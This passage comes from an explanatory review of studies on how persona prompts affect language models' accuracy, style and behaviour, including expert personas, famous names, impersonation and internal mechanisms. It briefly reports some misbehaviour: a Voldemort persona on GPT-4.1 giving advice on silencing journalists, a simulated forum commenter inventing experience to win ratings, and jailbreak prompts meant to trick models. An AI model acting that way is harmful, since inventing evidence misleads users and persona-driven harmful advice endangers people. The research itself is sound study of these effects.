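Irrelevant persona details had surprisingly large effects in the same experiments. Depending on the model, the robustness score differed significantly from zero on 14% to 59% of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Giving the persona a favourite colour affected Llama-3.1-70B, which had benefited most from expert personas, on 59% of tasks.

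The measure somewhat exaggerates the problem. It takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours, so chance alone would usually push it a little below zero. But chance would not produce a drop anywhere near 30 points on tests of this size.

On 3% to 14% of tasks, even the least accurate name or colour persona beat the prompt with no persona. A favourite colour has no obvious bearing on physics or law. As with the 18 demographic personas in the coding trial, adding any persona at all sometimes seems to help, perhaps because the extra line suits the format a model saw in training. A trial that compares an expert persona only with no persona can't separate such a gain from the effect of expertise, so a good trial also needs an irrelevant persona as a control.

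Relevant persona details had small effects in the expected direction. In a statistical model covering all the tasks, each step up in education added 0.7 points, and each step from a broad to a more precise speciality added 0.8. Each step closer to the subject of the question added only 0.2, so moving from an unrelated field to the right one would add about 0.4 points.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried two ways to make models less sensitive to names and colours in personas. One was to tell the models to ignore attributes that don't contribute to the task. The other was to have them answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in character. Both methods made the two largest models more robust without losing the benefit of expert personas, but they tended to reduce accuracy on smaller models.

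### Earlier trials with many roles

Two older trials covered far more roles, on models that are now outdated. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei et al., 2023) tested 162 roles, including 112 occupations as well as family members, friends and colleagues, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The study used models from four open families and was later extended to models from 2024. Compared with using no role, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, and none significantly raised it.

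Zheng and colleagues also found that roles score 0.4 percentage points higher on questions from their own field, such as a lawyer answering questions on law. The later results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues imply about the same gain from replacing an expert in an unrelated field with one in the right field. In *Scientific Agents*, the matched manual scored 0.3 points below the unrelated one, a difference well within the noise. Matching the expert to the question, which should matter most if personas draw out expertise, therefore seems to add half a point at best.

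In Zheng and colleagues' trial, telling the model whom it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer") worked slightly better than telling it who it was ("You are a lawyer"), which fits poorly with the idea that models benefit from playing an expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, addressed a different objection, that scores might differ between personas only because models are sensitive to small changes in wording. They compared 162 personas with a prompt with no persona and with a control group of 30 versions of "a helpful assistant", the original and 29 paraphrases written by GPT-4. Scores for the control group stayed close to the score with no persona, while scores for the personas varied much more. The content of a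 persona therefore affects accuracy beyond the effect of rewording.

Much of that spread came from personas that did badly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 38.6 points lower as a person with a fascist ideology than as its best persona. GPT-4's scores varied much less, with a gap of 4.6 points between its best and worst personas on average across three tests.

Personas with relevant expertise had mixed results. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all 193 prompts by their average accuracy across seven models. Prompting without a persona ranked first on MMLU as a whole. On psychology questions, the psychologist ranked first and prompting without a persona third. On law, the best legal persona ranked first and prompting without a persona second. On health questions, prompting without a persona ranked first, and the eleven health personas had an average rank of about 59.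 That low average is not surprising, since the group included a veterinarian and an orthodontist, but even the best health persona ranked fourth. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores were, and with this many prompts, a difference of a few places may be a fraction of a point.

### Where the evidence runs out

All of these trials score answers as right or wrong, so they cannot show whether a persona leads to a better experimental design or a clearer explanation of a contract. People often use personas for this kind of open-ended work. In the open-ended tasks of *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, a model judge rated most of the eight models higher for expert depth when they had a persona. GPT-5.4 gained 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing.

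Those tasks also came with requirements that a program could check, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. Personas reduced the share of answers that met all the requirements by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 78% to 58%. So a persona might make a model less reliable at doing what the user asked, even if it doesn't change factual accuracy.

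The accuracy trials also leave out most of the strongest models of 2026. Kassis used a fast, relatively cheap model, and the nine models in *Principled Personas* date from 2024. Salomon and colleagues used more capable models, but on only 12 tasks. The strongest models may have less to gain from a persona because they already reason at length and answer many test questions correctly. On the chemistry test in *Scientific Agents*, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored at least 92% under every prompt, which left little room for improvement. But none of these trials tested this on the strongest models with enough difficult questions to detect a one-point gain.

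## Does naming a famous expert add anything to a job title?

A job title specifies the field a model should write from. A famous name could add more information, because the training data probably include the person's own writing and a lot of commentary on how the person worked. If naming a skilled author produces better text, "You are Richard Feynman" should work better than "You are a physicist". But there seems to be no published experiment that compares a named expert with the matching job title, an invented name and no persona on the same questions. The evidence consists of a few demonstrations without those controls and a larger body of work on how well models imitate particular people, which is different from how well they reason.

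### Feynman and Noether at the whiteboard

In *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae*, Van Buren (2023) had GPT-4 write a conversation between Feynman and the mathematician Emmy Noether about a physics paper that appeared after GPT-4's training ended. In the usual double-slit experiment, light passes through two slits side by side and forms interference fringes. The paper described a version in time, in which a single slit in effect opens twice and the fringes appear in the frequencies of the light.

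When asked in one line to "tell me about double slit time diffraction", ChatGPT replied that the term was not widely recognised and offered a short guess. The simulated conversation between Feynman and Noether ended with a formula and Python code whose plot looked much like the published one.

The two prompts differed in much more than the names. The scenario explained what a double slit in time is, asked for equations and supplied Feynman's first line, in which he proposes writing down the wavefunction. Van Buren then typed some of Noether's lines himself. When GPT-4 made a mistake in calculating a probability from the wavefunction, his Noether pointed to the faulty step, and GPT-4 corrected the result, which in simpler notation is

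$$P = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos(\omega\tau)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the amplitudes of the light that passes at the first and second openings, $\tau$ is the time between them, $\omega$ is the light's frequency, and the last term produces the fringes. Van Buren's Noether next suggested looking at the frequency content, and then keeping the slit open for longer than an instant. Both ideas came from Van Buren, and together they lead to the published pattern.

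Van Buren also left an error in the final formula. Its interference term includes $2kx$, which depends on the position $x$, although $x$ had correctly cancelled out of the formula above. At a fixed position the extra term only shifts the fringes, so the plot could still resemble the real one. The plain reply was also better than the comparison suggests, since its short guess was that waves pass through a single slit at two different times. With the same hints, a plain conversation might have reached the same formula.

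The session does show that someone who knows some physics can steer GPT-4 through a derivation by writing part of a dialogue. To credit Feynman and Noether, a researcher would have to run the same scene with the same hints between "Physicist A" and "Physicist B", and again as ordinary requests, several times each. (Van Buren's prompt actually calls her "Elly" Noether, with no obvious ill effect.)

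His other example has the same gap. GPT-3.5 wrote dialogues in which Sherlock Holmes and Dr. Watson judged whether evidence supported a false claim about who funded a NASA ventilator. In nine of ten runs, they concluded that the evidence did not support it. The evidence never mentioned the supposed funders, so a plain question might have worked just as well. All ten runs used the same false claim, so a prompt that made the model reject every claim would have got a perfect score.

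### Simulated forum critics

In *Virtual Comments*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes using named personas for a different purpose, to get criticism of draft posts for the online forum LessWrong. Gwern considers chatbots' default feedback too flattering and obvious to be very useful. Asking for the comment that a particular forum member would write might prevent this.

The model would get much more than a name. Gwern would fine-tune it (train it further) on the forum's articles, comments and votes, or put them in the prompt. The model would then write comments as, say, Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two well-known writers on AI risk, and predict how readers would score each. The software would discard comments with low predicted scores, and the rest would disappear once the author published the post.

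This could be useful even if the imitation is poor, since an author can judge an objection on its merits. But Gwern reports no test, and points out the serious problem that a model aiming for a high rating tends to make up data or personal experience, because highly rated comments on LessWrong often cite them. In Gwern's example, a simulated Gwern dismisses a new idea by claiming to have tried it over a hundred times.

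A fair test would give the same forum text to a simulated member, a generic sceptic and a model simply asked for harsh criticism. Authors would see the comments without labels, and the researchers would count how many led to a justified change in the draft.

### Names that come with a method

Some studies of systems named after famous people report concrete results, but the systems are also given the person's method. *GuruAgents* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) built five agents modelled on famous investors and tested them on past data for NASDAQ-100 companies from late 2023 to mid-2025. The Warren Buffett agent returned 42.2% a year and beat the benchmarks, while the other four had mixed results. Its prompt described Buffett's investment philosophy, and it also had financial tools and a fixed reasoning procedure, so an agent with the same instructions and no name might have picked the same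 shares. The result could also have been luck, since this was the best of five agents over seven quarters.

Chess would allow a cleaner test, because software can score every move. In *chess llm*, Carlini got a language model to play by showing it the moves so far, under a header that names Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and gives their ratings as 2900 and 2800. Carlini thinks the header makes little difference but ran no comparison. *UniMaia* (2026), a study of chess models, uses one header with those two names and another that has question marks in place of names and gives only the players' ratings and the time limit. The rating serves as the job title here, since it indicates a player's skill but not their identity. Running one model with and without the names, at the same ratings, would show what the names add.

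### Four prompts that would settle it

For questions with known answers, the experiment needs four conditions.

| Condition | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| No persona | None |
| Job title | "You are a theoretical physicist." |
| Invented name | "You are Martin Ellery, a theoretical physicist." |
| Famous name | "You are Richard Feynman, a theoretical physicist." |

If $M$ is accuracy, the total effect of the famous name splits into three parts:

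$$M_{\text{famous}} - M_{\text{none}} = (M_{\text{famous}} - M_{\text{invented}}) + (M_{\text{invented}} - M_{\text{title}}) + (M_{\text{title}} - M_{\text{none}})$$

Only $M_{\text{famous}} - M_{\text{invented}}$ measures the effect of naming Feynman in particular. The difference between the results with an invented name and with only the job title measures the effect of adding any name. That effect may not be zero, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that even ordinary first names can shift accuracy.

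A job title alone does little to improve accuracy, so a famous name would need only a small gain to beat it. In *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025), accuracy on college physics was 48.37% with no persona, 49.02% with a physicist persona and 49.46% with a chemist persona. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), prompts such as "You are an expert in the field of philosophy" mostly changed scores by three points or less, in either direction.

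A single famous name might have an unusual effect, so the experiment should use perhaps twenty experts and as many invented names. It would need several thousand questions to detect a difference of one point. Some of the questions should fall outside anything the experts wrote about. If Feynman's name helps only on topics from his lectures, the model is probably recalling the lectures, which is useful but isn't better reasoning. If the questions are open-ended, the graders should not see the names, because a famous name may make an answer seem more credible.

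The experts should also vary in fame. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) points out that training data may contain little about obscure people. If a name works by evoking what the expert wrote, its effect should be smaller for less famous experts. A fifth prompt, "You are a famous physicist", could test whether fame helps without a name. *Role-Play Paradox in Large Language Models* (2024) already includes "Famous Scientist" among its roles.

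*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) has the closest existing control. It removed the names of book, television and animation characters from prompts, and models then played those characters less well. A name therefore seems to give a model information that the rest of the prompt leaves out. But the benchmarks measured how well models imitated the characters, so we can't infer from this result whether a model playing Feynman would solve more physics problems.

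### Playing Darwin without believing him

A named-expert persona might help more if the model takes on the person's view of the world and not just their voice. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to test whether models do this. A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. They trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements.

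They studied ten historical figures and five period types, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each, they had Claude write 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's presumed belief that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They also had it write 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

Given a detailed system prompt, the model answered as the character every time the researchers asked about its identity. A model playing Darwin in 1882 will even deny knowing about DNA. The model changed much less internally, where the probe's scores for the character's mistaken beliefs were only slightly more favourable than those for the matched falsehoods.

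After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, a model judge's rating of how well the answers fit the character rose from 59 to 87 out of 100. But the score for the character's mistaken beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

The model's behaviour fits this reading. The researchers had the fine-tuned model assert one of the character's mistaken beliefs, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character. Models given only a persona prompt stood by the mistaken beliefs even less often.

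An insensitive probe does not seem to explain the small shifts. Open Character Training, a more intensive method, trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. It increased the mistaken beliefs by 0.12 on the same scale, and the model then defended them 62% of the time.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model believes it. They also did not test whether any character solved problems better, so their study is only indirect evidence about expert prompting. Still, if playing Darwin barely changes how the model represents facts, the role is unlikely to have given it new biological knowledge. The role can, however, stop the model from using knowledge it already has, such as what it knows about DNA. A user who wants help with genetics would have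 to tell the model that this Darwin knows modern biology, and it is unclear what Darwin would then add besides style.

### One name, several depths

The effect of a named persona also depends on how the user sets it up. Berczi, Kim and colleagues examined this with PersonaScope (2026), a set of 30 items that measures how firmly a model holds an identity and, separately, how far it drifts towards harmful answers. Their personas were Voldemort, Darth Vader, Stalin and Marie Curie.

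GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort whether the researchers put biographical examples in the prompt, fine-tuned it or used a two-sentence system prompt, but its behaviour varied more. The version with biographical examples refused to say how a leader can silence critical journalists, while the fine-tuned and system-prompt versions gave advice.

On GPT-4.1, the short system prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning made Llama's answers fit the character better than prompting did, so which method works better probably depends on the model and on what the researchers measure. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 for depth of adoption, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.35. The same named-expert persona may therefore produce a thorough impersonation on one model and something close to the ordinary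 assistant on another.

The scores also depend on how the test questions are worded. On one item about Voldemort, replacing a leading question with an open one cut the score from 0.94 to 0.55.

Curie is the closest of the four to a named-expert persona. Models adopted her identity deeply with almost no drift in behaviour. But the drift score mainly counts harmful or misaligned answers, so it would not have shown an improvement in chemistry.

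### Passing for someone

Other researchers have asked people whether an imitation is convincing. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) built imitations of 12 people and had 114 of their acquaintances chat for three minutes with either the person or an imitation, on topics such as favourite holidays and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

| Who or what was chatting | Judged to be the real person (%) |
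|---|---|
| The real person | 70.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the person's messages, with a memory system | 44.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.00 |
| o1, prompted | 12.50 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.41 |

The prompted models had the same kind of memory system, and each also received a sample of the person's messages, so a lack of information about the person does not explain their low scores. They failed mostly because they sounded too polished and enthusiastic. The small Llama model passed more than three times as often as o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model that was much better at difficult problems, so evidently a model that reasons better is not always better at imitating a person.

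In a harder test, reported in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Twenty-five experts on his work then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

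The experts correctly identified Dennett's answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Nobody graded the arguments in the answers. GPT-3 reasoned poorly by the standards of later models, which suggests that a model can pass for a philosopher in short answers without being able to think as well as one.

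In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the role of people who had appeared on it. A representative sample of 948 British people rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers. The guests had to speak live on television, which partly explains why ChatGPT's answers were more coherent. But when participants compared the content, they judged about half of the real answers to be different from the imitations and only about a third to be similar. A simulated politician could easily give a convincing answer that the real politician would not have given.

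### Thinking like someone

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to test the reasoning itself. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and asked models to work out how each researcher would approach a new topic, from background and motivation to solution. The models could consult the researcher's earlier papers, but these were on other topics, so copying familiar methods would not be enough. A language model scored, from 1 to 5, how closely the output matched the reasoning in the researcher's real paper.

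The comparison included two useful controls, a model with no research history and a model with the history of some other researcher.

| Model | No history | Another researcher's history | The right researcher's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.22 | 2.94 | 3.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.41 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.62 |

All four models did better with the right researcher's history than with someone else's, but they did slightly better still with no history. The history somewhat affected their style of thought. For example, all four became a little better at avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised. When the models could read the researcher's other papers on the same topic, they scored higher than with no history, presumably because they could borrow methods from those papers.

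Human raters judged the outputs less favorably than the model judge did. Three senior PhD students reviewed 100 outputs from each set-up to decide whether the model had carried over the researcher's way of thinking. Given earlier papers on other topics, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 2% of cases and Qwen 3 235B in none. With papers on the same topic, the rates were 4% and 1%. The raters classed most of the rest as copies of past work or failed attempts at something deeper. They agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but successes were clearly rare.

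These scores measure how closely a model matches what the researcher did, so a model that found a better approach would lose marks. The same limitation applies to *Fund2Persona* (2026), which built personas from the records of 69 American share funds and found that they reproduced the managers' later portfolio decisions better.

An answer can also be sound without following the named person's method. One question in *InvestPhilBench* (2026) asks how the investor Benjamin Graham would apply his "margin of safety". Graham's documented method was to look for shares priced below two-thirds of a company's net assets. The answer instead estimates the company's value from its future earnings, as Buffett would. Both methods are defensible, so a user who knows only that Graham was a great investor would have no reason to notice the switch.

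## Why does a persona change a model's answers at all?

Expert personas do little to improve accuracy, but they change the length, tone and detail of answers, and in some models they lower scores by many points. Researchers have proposed four explanations for these effects, and each predicts different results.

| Explanation | What an experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The persona retrieves knowledge that a plain question leaves unused | A matched expert beats an unrelated persona |
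| The persona changes style and format | A judge's ratings change, but accuracy against an answer key does not |
| The persona lengthens the prompt | Other text of the same length has the same effect |
| The persona competes with factual recall | Accuracy falls, and falls further with longer personas |

### Twelve personas on six small models

The main study of these explanations is *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, in which Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave 12 personas to six open models, most with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Eight personas were experts, one for each category of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers a language model scores out of ten. The other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona came in three lengths, from about five tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to about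 150.

On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. Like Salewski and colleagues, the researchers took each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, so a persona could not help by triggering a chain of thought. On MT-Bench, long expert personas raised the score for extracting information from a text by 0.65 and lowered the coding score by the same amount. The long safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers. These figures appear to come from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B.

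Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the two stages of training. Pre-training gives a model facts and basic reasoning, while post-training teaches it to follow instructions about tone, format and safety. They suggest that a persona activates an "instruction-following mode" that impairs recall. This explanation is a conjecture, because the paper measures scores but has no experiment that detects the mode or shows that it impairs recall.

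The full results only partly fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's scores mostly fit, rising for role-play and extraction and falling for coding. But matched expert personas lowered Mistral-7B's scores in all eight categories, including writing (from 8.05 to 7.45) and role-play (from 8.60 to 7.05), where the explanation predicts improvement.

Hu and colleagues also apply the idea of recall loosely. They list reasoning among the abilities that come from pre-training, yet when the reasoning score rose by 0.40, they credited the category's structured format. Each category has only ten questions, and their results table gives an uncertainty of ±1.0 for Qwen's coding score with the expert persona, larger than the reported drop of 0.65.

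The safety result is easier to explain. The long persona tells the model to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which is an instruction to refuse. The bare sentence "You are a safety monitor" produced about half the gain, so the role has some effect of its own. The full gain was 14 more refusals on 79 JailbreakBench prompts. All the prompts were attacks, so we can't tell whether the persona also made the model refuse harmless requests.

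### Where the lost accuracy went

The results table gives the percentage accuracy on MMLU for five of the six models. R1-Distill models are small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

| Model | No persona | Matched expert | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
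| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Accuracy fell in every model, as the competition explanation predicts, but other causes probably account for some of the loss. One is that a persona in the system prompt normally replaces the default prompt that several of these models come with. When the researchers removed Llama's default prompt without replacing it, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.0%, so part of Llama's loss with a persona may come from the absence of its familiar default prompt.

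Llama's score on social science questions fell to 21.8% with the persona. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so losing access to its knowledge should not, by itself, push the model's score below that. The persona may have disturbed how Llama handles the answer letters, for example by making it favour one of them.

Qwen's whole loss came from two of the four subject groups, social science and a mixed group of other subjects. The researchers had no matching expert for these two, so they used the helpful assistant persona instead. With matched experts, Qwen scored the same on science (68.3%) and the humanities (63.6%) as it did without a persona. The paper's text reports damage in all four groups, but its table shows none for Qwen in the two groups with matched experts.

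### The dice problem

Hu and colleagues illustrate the damage with a question to Mistral-7B: what is the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice? There are 36 equally likely outcomes, and only one of them, a pair of ones, totals less than 3. So

$$P(\text{total} \ge 3) = 1 - \frac{1}{36} = \frac{35}{36}$$

Without a persona, Mistral gave this argument and answer, and the judge scored the response 9 out of 10. With the mathematician persona, Mistral also tried to count the totals below 3, but found "3 + 6 = 9" of them, which would make the probability 3/4. The judge scored that response 1.5.

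Mistral still chose the right method and then miscounted, so this doesn't look like a failure of recall. The longer versions of the persona even include instructions to double-check calculations and watch for off-by-one mistakes.

One answer could be bad luck, but Mistral's average over the ten maths questions also fell, from 9.05 to 6.10, when it played a mathematician. Its average across all 12 personas was 6.54, so most of the drop came from having any persona rather than from playing a mathematician in particular.

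Another result from Mistral supports the style explanation. When the model rated its own answers one at a time, it scored the mathematician persona's higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the persona's longer, step-by-step answers. The persona made the answers look more like careful mathematics to Mistral, but an outside judge rated them much worse.

### Would any persona do?

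If a persona works by retrieving expertise, the matched expert should clearly beat a persona picked at random, but on Qwen it did not. Over the whole of MT-Bench, Qwen scored 7.56 with no persona, 7.53 with the matched expert and an average of 7.61 across all 12 personas. In extraction, the specialist raised the score by 0.20, while the average persona raised it by 0.55. The science expert did beat the average persona on science questions, 8.55 to 8.08, but Qwen scored 8.60 on them with an empty system prompt.

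In the two R1-Distill models, every persona raised the average score for reasoning, coding and science. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 5.10 on coding without a persona, an average of 6.33 with one, and 6.55 with the software engineer persona. The writer and safety monitor personas imply no special knowledge of code, so expertise can't be the main cause.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra context strengthens the kind of reasoning these models learned from DeepSeek-R1. That is plausible, but they did not test 150 tokens of text without a persona. The coding score without a persona is also uncertain by 1.2 points, about as much as the apparent gain.

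*Cognitive Enhancement* comes closer to testing the effect of extra text. On MMLU, Qwen3-8B scored 78.2% both with and without a role prompt. Repeating the same role prompt several times raised the score to 81.5%, although repetition adds no information about the role. The 81.5% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from eight prompt languages. Extra text does not help every model, since repetition lowered Llama3-8B's score from 61.8% with a single role prompt to 59.4%.

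Longer personas do not always do more damage. The same researchers wrote richer descriptions of the expert for subjects where a simple role had hurt Qwen3-4B. The loss in anatomy shrank from 9% to 4%, and the loss in college physics disappeared. Because they picked subjects where the simple role had done badly, some recovery was likely by chance. Still, Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, which suggests that length has no fixed effect.

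### Does following instructions interfere with recall?

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) test the competition idea better in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took problems a model had already solved and turned features of each solution into five instructions, such as how many sentences to write or which method to use. The model then tried each problem again with these instructions added. Its earlier answer satisfied all five, so the model could have passed by repeating it.

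Models still often failed. Averaged over mathematics, code and questions that combine several facts, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 65.4% of the problems it had solved before, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4%. Telling the model to prioritize the correct solution over the instructions did not reliably help.

A control experiment shows that instructions are only part of the cause. Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with instructions, but added no requirements. Qwen2.5-7B then failed 7.3% of the problems it had originally solved, compared with 13.5% when it had to follow instructions. So for this model, more than half the loss could come from the longer wording alone.

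They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier parts of the text as it writes. Attention to the instructions was higher in failed answers than in successful ones. That fits the competition idea, but a model might also return to the instructions more often because it is already going wrong.

*SciMIF* (2026), a study of scientific questions that include images, found that added requirements generally reduced accuracy even in two large models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. But a short persona such as "You are a mathematician" imposes no specific requirement. Long personas do contain instructions, yet in Kassis's trial, manuals of about 2,500 words had no clear effect on the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Any competition between a persona and recall must have been small in that model, which reasons before it answers.

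Some evidence also goes against the idea that personas put models into an instruction-following mode, which should make them obey explicit instructions more often. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, all eight models obeyed them less often with a persona. Compliance fell mostly on rules about the content of the answer, and less on rules about its outer format. The personas may have conflicted with the instructions about what a good answer should contain. The drop hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for length, so longer answers do not explain it.

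### Can a persona bring out unused knowledge?

An example from the same study supports the retrieval explanation. A user asked for Python code to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a persona, the model described a generic prediction system. When the researchers added "as a data scientist", it suggested more suitable statistical methods and warned that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can harm patients with brain injuries. The model judge's score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

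The model evidently had this knowledge but left it out of the plain answer. Yet one would not especially expect a data scientist to give a medical warning about fluids. The persona may have signalled that the user wanted a detailed professional answer, and a direct request for one might have worked as well. Across the whole study, the gain in expert depth remained after adjustment for length, so longer answers do not fully explain it. Unsupported details, such as invented statistics, also increased, but that increase did not remain after the adjustment and seems to be a by-product of longer answers.

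*Cognitive Enhancement* also found that a role prompt improved a larger model's accuracy on MMLU, raising Qwen3-32B from 84.1% to 85.6%. The researchers attribute the gain to the model's better grasp of the role and the field. They didn't test a mismatched persona for comparison, so the role might have helped for some other reason. They describe their evidence as consistent with their hypothesis but not direct proof of it.

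Research on models' internals has so far shown more about how a persona influences the answer than about whether it adds knowledge. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave very small models prompts that differed by one word, such as "good student" and "bad student". They recorded the activity of one component under one persona, inserted it into a run with the other persona, and checked how the answer changed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the earliest layers build a representation of the persona word, and attention in the middle layers uses it to influence the answer. Negative student personas lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.27 percentage points on average, compared with positive ones.

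*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests one reason expert roles change so little. It compares the internal activity of three models as they play many different characters. The default assistant's activity is similar to that of roles such as generalist, consultant and analyst, so playing a consultant requires only a small change.

A model's manner also seems easier to change than its knowledge when researchers alter its internal activity directly. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, adding a pattern to this activity can adjust personality traits. The technique works less well for personas that depend on knowledge, such as particular public figures, and often makes the text less coherent.

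### Playing someone less able

If a description of a person determined how well a model reasons, a model should be able to play both weak and strong students. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, tested this on 100 school maths questions, asking each model every question three times. They first tried one-sentence descriptions of above-average and below-average students, but the answers were identical. They then wrote more detailed descriptions. For the weak student, they described someone who makes careless errors, lacks confidence and counts on fingers, and they explicitly told the model to make realistic mistakes. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

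| Model | No persona | Weak student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 94.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 97.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 97.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

Every model scored within three points of the baseline when playing the strong student, but scores for the weak student varied widely. According to the paper, most models lose less than 5% as the weak student, but only three of the seven do in this table. o1 kept its full 99%, even though a model judge rated the contrast between its two students at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3, so it changed its written reasoning without getting more answers wrong.

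Even when accuracy fell, the described ability did not determine by how much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74% as the weak student. With the same description of the student, it scored 93% when the prompt included an example of the student's work, and 27% when it had to review its first answer and make it fit the student better.

Other research has found that simulated students are often too good. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that models perform well even when told to simulate struggling students. *StudentSim* (2026) also identifies the opposite error, in which a model exaggerates a student's weakness and fails problems the student would have solved. On one of the study's two chess measures, GPT-5.4 scored below simpler models that track a student's state.

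*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 1,296 children aged one to six and took classic tests of whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief, for instance about where an object is after someone has moved it. The models answered correctly more often as the simulated child got older. Psychologists have written a great deal about the ages at which children pass these tests, which may have given the models a clearer pattern to imitate than a persona like "below average at maths" does.

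### Personas in a strategy game

A persona might affect decisions more than it affects exam answers. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tested this with a world-conquest game similar to Risk, using 50 personas that ranged from a geopolitical strategist to a young child laughing at a street performer. The models set priorities before the game, such as how strongly to favour attacking a weaker neighbour. Software then picked each move at random, weighted by these priorities.

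When GPT-4o set the priorities directly, personas that sounded like strategic thinkers did hardly any better than the rest. The correlation between a persona's rated strategic ability and its skill in the game was 0.08 in one run and 0.05 in another. In a second method, GPT-4o answered a personality questionnaire in character, with items such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions," and a fixed scoring rule turned the answers into priorities. The correlations rose to 0.49 and 0.40, and in one ranking the strategist came first and the child last.

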